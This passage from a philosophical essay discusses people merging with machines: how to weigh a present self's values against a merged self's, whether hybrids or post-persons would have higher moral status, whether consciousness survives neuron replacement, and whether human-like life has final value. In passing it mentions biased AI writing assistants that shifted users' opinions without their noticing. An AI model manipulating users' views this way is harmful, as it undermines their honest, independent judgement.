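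A deeper difficulty is that the two sets of scores may have no common scale. A self's scores can show which options it prefers, and how strongly relative to its other preferences. For example, if a person would swap a certainty of one thing for an even chance of another, we learn something about how much more she values the second. But her choices don't show whether one of her points is worth as much as one of her merged self's. The merged self's 60 and 90 could just as well be 30 and 45, or 120 and 180, because all three pairs describe the same preferences.

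| Merged self's scores for staying and merging | Merging wins if w is below |
|---|---|
| 30 and 45 | 3/11 (about 0.27) |
| 60 and 90 | 3/7 (about 0.43) |
| 120 and 180 | 3/5 (0.60) |

With equal weights, merging comes out worse in the first two rows and better in the last, although neither self has changed its mind about anything. Giving every self a range from 0 to 100 would settle the numbers, but only by assuming that the best life matters equally to each of them. That assumption is doubtful if one self can feel far more than the other.

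People use memory to make rough comparisons between their past and present selves. A man of sixty may recall how badly he wanted to be a footballer at fifteen and compare it with how much he now wants grandchildren. A hybrid who remembered being human might do the same. But her memory of how much she once cared could be unreliable, since even people who wrote with a biased AI assistant seem to have misremembered their earlier opinions.

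Weighing also lets an implant's maker change the result by making the merged self approve of merging. Suppose the maker adjusts the implant so that the merged self gives merging 99 and her old life 0. On the original scale, merging now wins whenever w is below 99/139, or about 0.71. The present self would lose as much as before, and the only new argument for merging is that the implant has been set to produce approval.

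### Tests of how the change comes about

Because scores can mislead in this way, it may be better to judge how a person's values changed than to compare the values themselves. One requirement is that the person understood the change beforehand. Paul's argument implies that nobody could fully understand merging before doing it, but people could still learn a good deal from those who had already merged. Facts about these people's lives would be more useful than their verdicts, because a hybrid who calls merging wonderful is judging by new standards. If most hybrids stopped visiting their parents within two years, for example, people who hadn't merged could judge that fact by their own standards.

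The change should also be free of manipulation. A person's sense that nobody is manipulating her is poor evidence of that, because warnings did not protect people from the biased writing assistants. Other people's choices can also create pressure. Vaccari quotes an example from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen in which a hundred people compete for a fixed supply of jobs or partners. If fifty enhance themselves, the rest must do the same or lose out, and many end up with an enhancement they would not otherwise have wanted.

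Being able to reverse a change protects a person less than it seems to. A hybrid who can switch off her implant will do so only if she wants to, and the implant may be the reason she doesn't. She could agree beforehand to spend a month without it after the first year and decide during that month whether to keep it, much as doctors asked the Dutch Parkinson's patient to choose with his stimulator off. But a year of living differently might have changed her in ways that switching off the implant could not undo. An upload whose original brain no longer existed would have no body to return to.

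Finally, the test could be whether both selves endorse the change. Each self would only have to rank the options, so no common scale is needed. If both rank merging above staying, merging comes out ahead whatever the weights and units. In the worked example, merging fails this test because the present self rates staying at 60 and merging at 20.

Gradual change can defeat this test. Bostrom says a person would most clearly survive the transition if, among other conditions, it happens slowly, she freely and competently chooses each step, and she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. Blackford likewise wants radical enhancement to proceed through moderate steps, with "successive stocktakes" along the way. But a woman might approve of each of fifty steps, judging each by the values the previous one left her with, and end up with a life she would have rejected with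 horror at the start. A stocktake would reveal this only if it compared her with who she was before the first step, perhaps using a statement she wrote then about what she was unwilling to lose.

Such a statement would sometimes protect bad values. The landowner who despised his peasants would have written that he never wanted to pity them, and a test that required his consent would have kept him as he was.

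## Whether hybrids would have higher, equal or lower moral status

People who merged with machines might come to think and feel far more than anyone does now, or they might lose the ability to feel. Either change could alter what others owed them and what they owed people who had not merged.

### Respect and interests

Philosophers in this debate mostly rely on one of two models of moral status. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, takes the models' names from the philosopher David DeGrazia. Under the respect model, which descends from Immanuel Kant, a person is a being who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it. Everyone who meets that threshold is owed the same respect, however well they reason. Persons are also inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for a greater benefit except perhaps in an extreme emergency. Animals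 that can feel also matter morally, but people may sacrifice them for a large enough benefit.

Under the interests model, everything that can feel has moral status, and nothing else raises or lowers it. How others should treat a being depends on what it stands to gain or lose. If a lifeboat can't hold both a woman and a dog, the woman should stay because she would lose more by dying, not because her interests count for more than the dog's.

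Neither model depends on what a being is made of. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar imagines a sheep whose cybernetic modifications give it a person's mental powers, and thinks it should then have a person's protections. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. An implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor makes no such difference. The hard cases are hybrids with much greater abilities than people have, and hybrids who might not be conscious.

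The respect model has well-known difficulty explaining the moral status of babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't answer for what they do. Nearly everyone believes that they are as inviolable as other humans. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) describes how some philosophers use this belief to argue that common attitudes to animals are inconsistent. Defenders of the model usually reply that potential abilities count, or that belonging to a group that normally has those abilities does. But loosening the link between ability and status to protect babies also weakens the case that extra ability would raise a hybrid above everyone else.

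### The dispute over post-persons

In 2009, Allen Buchanan doubted that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. As Agar reports, Buchanan holds that once a being can reason practically and take part in mutual accountability, getting better at either makes no difference to its status. More intelligence would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan also points out that nobody has described what a higher threshold would be, though he grants that this failure of imagination does not prove the idea incoherent.

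DeGrazia answers by imagining beings in 2145 who typically learn ten or twelve languages, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and are impartial whenever morality requires it. They so rarely act against their better judgement that they regard doing so as a psychological disorder. To them, ordinary people look like haphazard moral agents. Buchanan can say that ordinary people are still accountable, but DeGrazia replies that a trained dog is slightly accountable too, since its owner can expect it not to bite friends of the family. If the dog's slight accountability leaves it below persons, post-persons could use the same reasoning to place ordinary people below themselves. DeGrazia tentatively concludes that it would be better to give up levels of status and adopt the interests model.

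Buchanan thinks accountability matters because it changes how others must treat a being. They have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, and they need a special justification for coercing it. He doesn't see how a greater capacity for accountability could make another difference that large. This seems right about the beings DeGrazia describes, who are simply much better at things people already do. One of them could explain a decision to a slow human listener, and the listener could raise an objection that deserved an answer.

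Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, relays another complaint, from the philosopher Stan Husi, that a person who loses enough rationality drops below the threshold for their moral status, but no gain in rationality raises them to a higher status. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously. Yet many thresholds work this way. A committee can lose its quorum when a member leaves, but if it already has a quorum, an extra member gives it no new powers. The asymmetry does need a justification, and Buchanan's is that a being either can or can't respond to reasons.

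Agar argues that higher moral statuses probably exist even though people can't describe them. He calls Buchanan's threshold strong, meaning that no improvement above it affects status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but large ones may. For example, students in a language school's intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal, but anyone who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. A weak threshold is compatible with human equality because humans differ only moderately.

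Inviolability might also come in degrees. Agar takes this point from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a town. If saving a certain number of lives would justify killing one innocent person, we might have to save more lives to justify killing a post-person.

Agar argues that if status depends on a mental capacity, beings who lack that capacity can't properly understand it, so it is unsurprising that people can't describe the next threshold. He says people should defer to beings who can, much as he accepts on mathematicians' authority that 0.999… equals 1. To predict what those beings would conclude, he counts three known statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sentient animals, and the status of persons. He thinks there is likely a status above that of persons because practical reason, like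 mathematics, has no upper limit.

Three cases are a small basis for this inference, as Agar partly concedes. They also don't lie on a single scale, which is a bigger problem. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, which a rock can't do even slightly. Under the respect model, a person differs from a sheep because others can reason with a person. The known cases therefore give little reason to expect that a large enough increase in reasoning would create a new status. Deferring to post-persons is also risky because they would be judging their own case. Humans do the same when they rank themselves above sheep, which is a reason to be suspicious of both rankings.

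Agar also claims that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, and his argument for this does not depend on his species-relativism. He assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, and worries about what morality would then allow. People do not accept lethal experiments on one another, even for a large medical benefit, but they perform them on monkeys. If post-persons existed, ordinary people would keep their protection from such experiments if it depends on their ability to reason, but would lose it if it depends on nobody having a higher moral status than they do.

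Agar favours the second explanation because, at each known gap in status, the higher beings may use the lower ones for their own benefit. Post-persons studying their own diseases might find ordinary humans ideal experimental subjects, since the two would be closely related. The humans would benefit little from the results, just as no hospital would treat a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. Agar concludes that post-persons would be extremely "morally needy" and that, since nobody has a duty to create them, people should avoid doing so.

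Michael Hauskeller denies both that enhanced beings would probably have a higher moral status and that creating them would be wrong if they did. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock, for example, has no status because nothing anyone does to it matters to it. If he is right, counting the existing statuses can't show that there is a higher one. Agar would have to identify something about post-persons that makes it less bad to harm a human. Their intelligence doesn't obviously do that, because a man killed in an experiment suffers and loses just as much whether or not the experimenter is a genius.

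*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, a reply to Agar's earlier book *Humanity's End*, argues that only a morally impermissible harm would give humans a reason to stop enhanced people from coming into existence, and that morally enhanced people would be unlikely to cause such harm. This argument seems too quick. A grocer who will lawfully lose customers to a new supermarket has a reason to oppose its construction, although perhaps only a self-interested one. Agar also directs his complaint at the people who choose to create post-persons, not at what the post-persons later do.

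Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Monkeys may be worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Douglas argues that the proper comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only as morality allows, and it is unclear whether animals in that world would be worse off than if humans had never existed.

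Even uncompensated harms could be outweighed. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to introduce humans into a world with all the present animals but no persons. The animals would suffer, but many of the humans would have rich lives, and it is not clear that the observer should refrain. Also, if people became post-persons by enhancement and remained the same individuals, sacrificing them would become harder to justify. This would benefit people who already exist, so it doesn't raise the non-identity problem.

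Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that ordinary people might lose some immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity getting worse. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 people each have an immunity of 10, while the animals around them have 2. Ninety of the people merge with machines and rise to 12, and the other ten fall to 8. The average among the 100 rises from 10 to 11.6, and the animals, who were already worst off, stay at 2. Whether the new distribution is better depends on how one judges it. The average is higher and those at the bottom are no worse off, but the 100 people are no longer equal, and the ten who fell to 8 could reasonably mind that.

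People who didn't merge could also lose a great deal even if they kept equal moral status. Gray reports Buchanan's comparison with card games, in which people who can play only Go Fish can't contribute to a game of bridge, so the bridge players may limit their part in it. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version. Adults maintain democratic institutions that exclude children and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand, and greatly enhanced beings might claim the same right to replace today's institutions with ones too complex for ordinary people to take part in. Gray expects such beings to have the patience to play Go Fish, as adults do with children. But adults who play cards with children don't usually let them make the household's financial decisions, so this patience might not extend to sharing political power.

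### One rescue under both models

Suppose a fire traps Ines, a hybrid, in one room and five ordinary people in another, and firefighters can reach only one room. Ines can expect 200 more years of life at two units of welfare a year, while each of the others can expect 40 more years at one unit a year.

If there is only one threshold, as Buchanan thinks, the firefighters are choosing between one person and five equal persons. Most people would save the five, although some philosophers think that equal respect requires giving everyone an equal chance of rescue. If there is a second threshold and Ines is above it, the right choice depends on how many ordinary people one post-person outweighs, and nobody has explained how to find that number. Under the interests model, the firefighters compare losses. The model has no rule on whether to add up different people's losses. If the firefighters do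 add them up, Ines would lose 400 units and the five would lose 200 between them.

The table changes one feature of the case at a time, on the assumption that each post-person, if any exist, outweighs five ordinary people.

| Version of the case | Respect, one threshold | Respect, two thresholds | Interests, losses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, with Ines a far better reasoner than the others | Save the five | Save Ines | Save Ines (400 against 200) |
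| Ines reasons far better but has the same prospects as each of the others | Save the five | Save Ines | Save the five (200 against 40) |
| Ines has her long, rich life ahead but reasons no better than the others | Save the five | Save the five | Save Ines (400 against 200) |

DeGrazia's preferred model therefore doesn't guarantee ordinary people priority, or even equal priority. They would have the same moral status as Ines but would still die, because she would lose more by dying.

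The models differ most sharply over whether someone may kill to save Ines. Suppose she needs an organ and a surgeon could get it only by killing one healthy person. Under the respect model with one threshold, the killing is plainly wrong. If Ines is a post-person and Agar is right about what that permits, it might be allowed. If one only adds up interests, the killing produces a gain of 360 units. Most people who accept the interests model would want a further rule against such killings, and they would have to justify it without appealing to the inviolability of persons.

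### Arguments that enhancement would raise or lower status

Terrill goes further than DeGrazia, arguing that anyone who accepts the respect model must in principle give post-persons a higher status, because the model requires respect for mental capacities and post-persons would have more sophisticated ones. Terrill compares refusing to do so to treating a brilliant mathematician as if they didn't know basic arithmetic. On this view, post-persons would have full status, and ordinary people would fall to the partial status that animals have now. Terrill suggests that people worried by this should strengthen the protections for beings with partial status while they still can.

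The argument is poorly supported. Terrill defines post-persons as having a higher status, so the main question is whether any enhanced being would fit that definition. The claim that ordinary people would be downgraded depends on describing their capacities as rudimentary compared with those of post-persons. But under the respect model, as Buchanan understands it, status depends on whether a being can reason and be held accountable, and ordinary people would still meet that standard if more intelligent beings existed. The advice about animals is sensible anyway, though there are better reasons to treat them well than the hope of setting a good example for post-persons.

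Gray argues that radical enhancement would lower a being's moral status because status depends on vulnerability. The more easily others can harm a being, mentally or physically, the more protection it deserves. Enhanced people might have light-emitting fibres throughout the brain and a small computer that let them choose their moods, reduce pain and switch off fear. Gray admits that the gap between current technology and such implants is "magical".

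In one of Gray's cases, a patient needs an organ and two hospitals have willing donors. One hospital has anaesthetics, but the staff at the other do not believe in them, so it would be better to take the organ from a donor at the first. An enhanced donor is like a donor at the first hospital, since she could block the pain and calm herself beforehand. In the other case, a ship is sinking, and Gray would have the enhanced board the lifeboats last because they would not feel the cold water or fear drowning, and because their greater capacities would already have let them experience more of life.

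These cases show that it matters how much a being would suffer, as the interests model already implies, but not that a being who suffers less has a lower status. Gray mentions genetic mutations that greatly reduce pain in some people, and few people would put them last in line for a lifeboat. An enhanced passenger who drowned calmly would also lose the rest of her life, which might have been long and happy.

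It is also doubtful that hybrids would be less vulnerable. The maker of Ana's implant can alter it at will, which exposes her to a kind of harm that no ordinary person faces. If moral status rose with vulnerability, a security update that protected her from the maker would lower her moral status.

### Hybrids who gain more from the same resources

A hybrid with no higher moral status could still have a very large claim on resources if she turned them into welfare more efficiently. Suppose an ordinary man and a hybrid share 100 units of electricity. His welfare is the square root of his units, and hers is ten times the square root of her units. Each extra unit therefore helps less than the one before, as is usually true of food or money.

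To maximize the total, the last unit each person gets must do the same amount of good. If he gets x units and she gets y, then 1/√x = 10/√y, so y = 100x.

| Rule for sharing | Man's units | Hybrid's units | Man's welfare | Hybrid's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 70.7 |
| Greatest total welfare | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99.5 |
| Equal welfare | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

Because she is efficient, she would get 99% of the electricity under a rule that seeks the largest total welfare, but 1% under a rule that gives priority to whoever has less. Both rules count a unit of welfare the same whoever has it, and the interests model doesn't favour either, because equal consideration of interests can mean following either one. Under the respect model, one might first guarantee the man enough to live decently and then argue about how to divide the rest.

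Schwitzgebel asks whether people should yield to an AI system capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human, or count as its moral equals. He also imagines a planet-sized machine that feels intense pleasure but cannot think. These extreme examples raise the question of which matters most for moral status: the depth of a being's pleasures and sufferings, its reasoning, or activities such as friendship and art. Nobody has had to decide, because humans appear to exceed every other animal in all three. A hybrid who used an implant to suppress nearly all feeling but reasoned brilliantly would clearly be a person under the respect model, but would have little at stake under the interests model.

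The table also assumes that one unit of her welfare equals one of his. Their behaviour can't establish this, just as it can't establish that the scores a person's present and merged selves give to merging are on the same scale. A hybrid could say that she felt ten times as much as he did, but she would have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Whether consciousness would survive replacement

A being that feels nothing has no moral status under the interests model, and few supporters of the respect model would call it a person. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI system with no conscious experience falls far short of personhood, while one with the full range of human experience is a person whatever else is true of it. He limits these claims to AI, but it would be odd not to apply them to an upload or to a brain that surgeons had replaced piece by piece.

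According to a familiar argument in the philosophy of mind, consciousness would survive such a replacement. Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that receive and send the same signals at the same moments as the neurons did. Her behaviour, including what she says about her experience, never changes. If she feels nothing at the end, her consciousness either vanished with a single replacement or faded gradually. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron among billions could end her consciousness. If it faded, then at some point she had only a faint remnant of experience but sincerely insisted that the sunset looked as vivid as ever, although nothing had gone wrong with her reasoning. Both possibilities seem incredible, so it is more likely that her consciousness survived.

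The argument assumes that a device can copy everything about a neuron that matters for consciousness. Schwitzgebel notes that some reasonable theories tie consciousness to specific biological processes. If a neuron's chemistry matters as well as its signals, the devices leave something out, and we should expect a woman who has them to speak normally but have only faint experience. Her reports can't settle the question, because the devices guarantee that she will call the sunset vivid whether or not she experiences it. After deep brain stimulation, relatives sometimes noticed changes that patients had missed, but this woman's relatives would see no change in her.

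Anyone considering the operation should therefore be cautious, even if they find the argument persuasive. Patients can complain if most treatments leave them worse off, but after a treatment that ended experience and left speech intact, they would all still say they were satisfied. A patient who went back to her own neurons for a month could not detect the loss either, because the devices would have left her with the same memories that the neurons would have. Replacing only a small part of the brain would limit the possible loss.

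Real devices would probably be imperfect copies, so patients' reports could provide some evidence of whether their experience had changed. If a patient with a replaced visual area said that colours had gone dull, that would be good evidence of a loss. A report of no change would be much weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because the device might have preserved her reports without preserving the experience.

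### Rights for beings who may or may not be persons

Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build sophisticated AI systems before anyone can settle whether such systems are conscious. He says a system has "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it might be a person and also reasonable to think it might fall far short of being one. Withholding full rights from such systems risks enslaving and killing persons, possibly billions of them, while granting full rights risks sacrificing human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice.

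To show how serious the first risk is, Schwitzgebel imagines an owner who deletes a system that has a 15% chance of being a person, then spends the $10 a month it cost to run on a streaming service. That may be morally similar to taking a one-in-six chance of killing a bystander in order to watch some films. For the second risk, he imagines a fire with six robots that might be persons in one room and five humans in another. If the robots have full rights, rescuers should save them and let the humans die, even though the robots may be no more conscious than toasters. Full rights would also restrict safety testing, because a developer might no longer be allowed to deceive a system about whether its surroundings were real.

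One compromise is to weight rights by probability. Six robots that each have a 15% chance of being a person would count as 0.9 of a person, so rescuers would save the five humans, and it would take 34 robots to outweigh them. Each robot would also get 15% of a vote. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory. If the robots are persons, the policy makes them second-class citizens, and if they are not, rescuers will still leave humans to die whenever there are enough robots in the other room. Both complaints are fair, but any policy adopted under uncertainty will be wrong in some cases, and a weighted one might still do less expected damage than giving the robots full rights or none.

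Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose avoiding the dilemma by not creating AI systems whose claim to human-like consideration is unclear. Developers would build only systems that they could be confident were not persons, or that everyone should reasonably accept as persons. Schwitzgebel concedes that this might block valuable advances and would require companies and governments to cooperate, which is unlikely.

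The policy fits hybrids badly. An engineer can decide not to build a robot whose moral status is in doubt, but a woman who replaces her brain in stages is certainly a person when she begins, and any doubt about her status grows with each operation. The state would have to forbid her to go beyond some point, or decide later whether to withdraw rights she already had.

There is a strong case for letting patients keep their legal protection as their treatment progresses. If they lost it, some would refuse treatment they needed, and anyone who wanted their property would have a motive to question whether they were still conscious. The risk is that a thing without feelings might keep a dead patient's house and take somebody's place in a lifeboat. An upload makes the question harder, because the original person could still be alive and claiming the same house.

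### Counting minds that divide or join

Even if an upload were certainly a conscious person, some people think its ability to copy itself would lower its moral status, because a person who could be replaced would matter less. Schwitzgebel answers that this overrates the importance of being impossible to duplicate. Discovering that a man had an exact double on another planet wouldn't make it more acceptable to kill him. It is harder to determine how many persons there are after the copying and what each of them may claim.

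Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can divide and merge at will. It splits into a thousand copies one day, and the next day they recombine into one individual who remembers everything the copies did. Later it splits again, but this time 200 of the copies go on to live separate lives. If every copy gets a vote and a full share of public benefits, the being can divide just before an election and choose the winner. If the copies have to divide one vote and one share of benefits among themselves, those who want to live independently will be poor and nearly voteless unless they merge again, and merging might be like a death sentence for them.

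This could quickly become a practical problem. An upload that doubled every week would have more than a million copies after 20 weeks. A state could make each copy wait 18 years for a vote, as it does with children, but that would only delay someone who planned ahead. Children also often grow up to disagree with their parents, whereas exact copies start with the same opinions. It might be fairer to limit copying. Under the respect model, it is hard to justify a thousandth of a vote to a copy that has its own friends, work and memories. A limit on copying would restrict one being's freedom to make others, but it would not lower the status of anyone who already existed.

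A copy's claim to rescue also depends on what it was going to do next. Suppose a fire breaks out on Thursday evening, when the thousand copies are still almost identical. A copy about to merge would lose little more than a day's experiences if it burned, because its other memories would survive in the other copies, while a copy about to start a separate life would lose that whole life. Under the interests model, the second copy therefore has a much stronger claim, although nobody could have told the two apart by examining their minds that morning. Under the respect model, firefighters owe both the same respect, because each is a person who can reason and answer for what it does. Under either model, the pain of burning counts separately for each copy.

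Minds that joined would pose the opposite problem. Suppose ten people link their brains so closely that they share most of their thoughts. Under the respect model, it matters whether each of them can still be held to account. If one of the ten can object to a plan and the others owe her an answer, there are still ten persons, however much they share. If nobody can object because every decision is made by all of them at once, there may be only one. Agreement alone doesn't show that they have become one person, since a couple who always vote the same way are still two voters. Under the interests model, it matters how many subjects of experience remain. A fully merged mind would have one headache where ten separate people would have ten, and its claim to pain relief would be no stronger than anyone else's unless its headache was worse.

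Such a union could end loneliness and misunderstanding among people who had freely chosen it, and they might do things together that none of them could do alone. But they would give up nine of their ten votes, and each might cease to exist as a separate individual. As long as each could still withdraw with her own memories and opinions, though, a state would have good reason to go on counting ten citizens. If the link became so complete that no separate individual remained to withdraw, there would be nobody to cast the other nine votes.

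## Whether the continuation of human-like life is valuable in itself

Suppose that over the next two centuries everyone freely merged with machines without suffering, and the resulting hybrids lived well. Nobody would have wronged anyone, but many people would still feel that something worth keeping had ended. They would be right if human-like life is valuable in itself, because its end would then be a loss even if nobody was worse off. Most of the relevant arguments come from philosophers writing about what would be bad about human extinction, and hybrids would count as a continuation of humanity much more plausibly on some of these arguments than on others.

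### Frick's argument that humanity has final value

The simplest explanation of why extinction would be bad is that it would prevent a great many good lives. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, calls this the welfare aggregation view. It holds that the value of humanity's future is only the sum of the welfare in future lives, so timing makes no difference. Ten trillion people living at once on many planets and dying out within a century would be just as good as the same number living equally good lives spread over a million years.

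Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues instead that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He points to its capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. People who recognise this sort of value in a thing cherish and protect it, but they needn't want more of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can want to preserve without wanting a second one. On Frick's view, humanity's value likewise gives people a reason to make it last, but not to make it as numerous as possible.

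This helps people who hold what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the belief that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. They can't object that extinction prevents happy lives, but they can still object that it destroys something of final value.

Finneron-Burns finds a gap in Frick's argument. The Sphinx can last for millennia, but humans die, so humanity lasts only if people keep having children. If final value belongs to each individual human, people could fully respect that value and still let humanity die out. She compares humanity to a forest, whose admirers must replace dead trees even if they don't want a second forest. The comparison also seems to repair Frick's argument, as long as he attributes the value to humanity as a whole. Preserving humanity would then require enough new people for it to continue, but not as many as possible.

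Frick has a harder time answering sceptics who doubt that art has value in itself. They think a painting sealed for ever in an empty cave has no value, because paintings matter only for what they give to those who see them. If they are right, the comparison with art suggests that humanity's value also lies in what it gives to somebody, which the welfare aggregation view already covers. People who think burning the sealed painting would be a loss will find Frick much more persuasive.

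### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

Even if humanity has final value, it might be better to replace it with something that has more. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a general bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a town could demolish its medieval church and use the stone to build a slightly more beautiful one. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would approve. Cohen describes two attitudes that would lead a person to refuse. She might value this church as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its relation to her, perhaps because her parents married there. He also considers, more briefly, the idea that people must accept some things as given and should not try to control everything.

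*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains that people who think we should always bring about the most value can reply by treating historical significance as a source of final value. The old church then has a source of value that the new one lacks, so keeping it may produce the most value after all. Humanity's long history could count in its favour in the same way, though a successor would gradually acquire a history of its own.

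In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions of Cohen's idea, and favours the last. The term "object-affecting" echoes "person-affecting" views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. A parallel claim about objects would be that demolishing the church is bad for the church, while never building the better one isn't bad for any object. Applied to humanity, this would give people a reason not to destroy what exists but no matching reason to create a superior successor.

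One objection is that an earlier human species with Cohen's attitude would have had the same reason to prevent the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. A conservative can accept this. The attitude favours whatever valuable things already exist, so different species would have had reason to preserve different things, just as people who all have a duty to their parents have duties to different parents.

The more serious difficulty is how strong the bias should be. If the new church were only slightly more beautiful, many people would keep the old one, but fewer would if the old one were unsafe and the new one could also house the homeless. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen warning readers not to expect him to say how far people should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. Without some idea of how strong the bias should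 be, nobody can tell whether it would outweigh, for example, the lives that merging with machines might save.

### Scheffler on how present lives depend on later ones

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that people depend more than they realise on the "afterlife", by which he means the life of other people after one's own death. He imagines someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He thinks many people in her position would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. Scheffler expects a similar loss of purpose if everyone became infertile, although nobody would then die early.

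This shows at most that present people have a stake in the future, not that humanity has value in itself. If a drug allowed everyone to work contentedly despite the approaching asteroid, Scheffler's first argument would give them less reason to divert it. Fanciullo reports that in a later book Scheffler adds reasons to keep "the chain of human generations" going indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish, and that these reasons do not depend on anyone's attachments.

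The argument from present projects must also allow for humanity almost certainly dying out some day. It would be strange if the last generation's lack of successors made every earlier generation's work pointless. If a doctor cures a woman of cancer at forty, she gains the rest of her life whether or not the species lasts another million years. Scheffler's argument is therefore strongest for projects with distant goals and for traditions whose participants hope that others will continue them.

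Fanciullo also describes an argument from Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that people would wrong earlier generations by letting humanity end. Those generations made grave sacrifices for their descendants and for the long-term future of the species, and Kaczmarek and Beard think the sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. That condition seems too strong as stated. A soldier who died to free his grandchildren did something worthwhile if they lived in freedom, even if they decided to have no children.

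### Williams's defence of partiality to humans

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more direct loyalty to human beings in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains his reasoning. Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Human ethics comes from humans, so it is unsurprising that much of it is about them. He argues that it is enough that "human beings matter more to us", even if they do not matter more in some absolute sense.

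Critics such as Peter Singer think that moral concern should depend on properties like sentience or rationality, not on species. Williams asks why those properties should matter. If the critics answer that the properties matter to us, he replies that being human does too. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing rational beings, he replies that they are again relying on the cosmic point of view. In the University of Oregon's announcement of his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says his opponents try to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

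*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, contains the good reply that critics can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important. A woman who cares as much about pigs as about people needn't think that the two matter equally from a cosmic point of view. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Williams can only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his. His defence therefore makes loyalty to humans permissible but not obligatory.

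Critics compare this loyalty to racism. Williams answers that racists have usually discriminated without stating a reason or made up reasons about intelligence and the like, while people who favour humans do so openly and treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason. Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, since a racist could treat race as a sufficient reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have in fact worked, and that Williams admitted the difference did not rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

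Savulescu's argument is stronger here. A man who openly said "he's white, and that's enough" would still be a racist, even if he offered no false theory. Loyalty is easier to defend if it has limits. For example, a mother may spend more on her own children but may not steal from her neighbour's. Grau defends only a modest claim of this sort, that being human can count morally, and he allows that some non-humans might have equal or higher moral status.

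Williams also noted that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and demand their freedom, whereas other animals never will. This may explain why few people feel they need to justify favouring humans over cattle. The same explanation would not apply to hybrids or uploads, who could ask for a justification and would be entitled to a better one than that they are not one of us.

Williams tested his opponents' view by imagining wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. He suspected that people who cared only about impartial standards would have to collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a people defends its culture against assimilation. Williams knew that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. The comparison shows that people can resist without believing that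 their own side is better. But people who merge with machines are insiders, so they are more like members of a culture who decide to change it than outsiders who try to assimilate it.

### Hoel's plea that humanity stay human

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that keeping humanity human should be as central a goal as preventing extinction. His first reason is that humanness has moral worth beyond happiness. The drugged citizens of *Brave New World* are happy, but readers recognise the book as a dystopia because its characters lack human relationships. His second is that people can't apply their ethics to beings who differ too much from them. For example, he asks what murder would mean for a digital mind that can copy itself without limit.

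Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective term and proposes a "Shakespeare Test". A future passes if its inhabitants can still appreciate Shakespeare and aspects of his plays still fit their lives. He applies the test to three futures he finds horrible. Genetically designed people might regard Shakespeare as a Neanderthal, machines without consciousness could not appreciate anything, and a group mind might absorb everyone's separate experiences into one. He likens this last future to "the murder of billions" and sees Musk's plan to link brains with machines as a step towards it. He would rather people organise, as in a trade union, than transform themselves to compete with AI.

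His two reasons conflict, because if people can't judge inhuman futures, they can't call them horrors either. But people can judge his example of the copied mind, since a copy about to begin a separate life has that life to lose.

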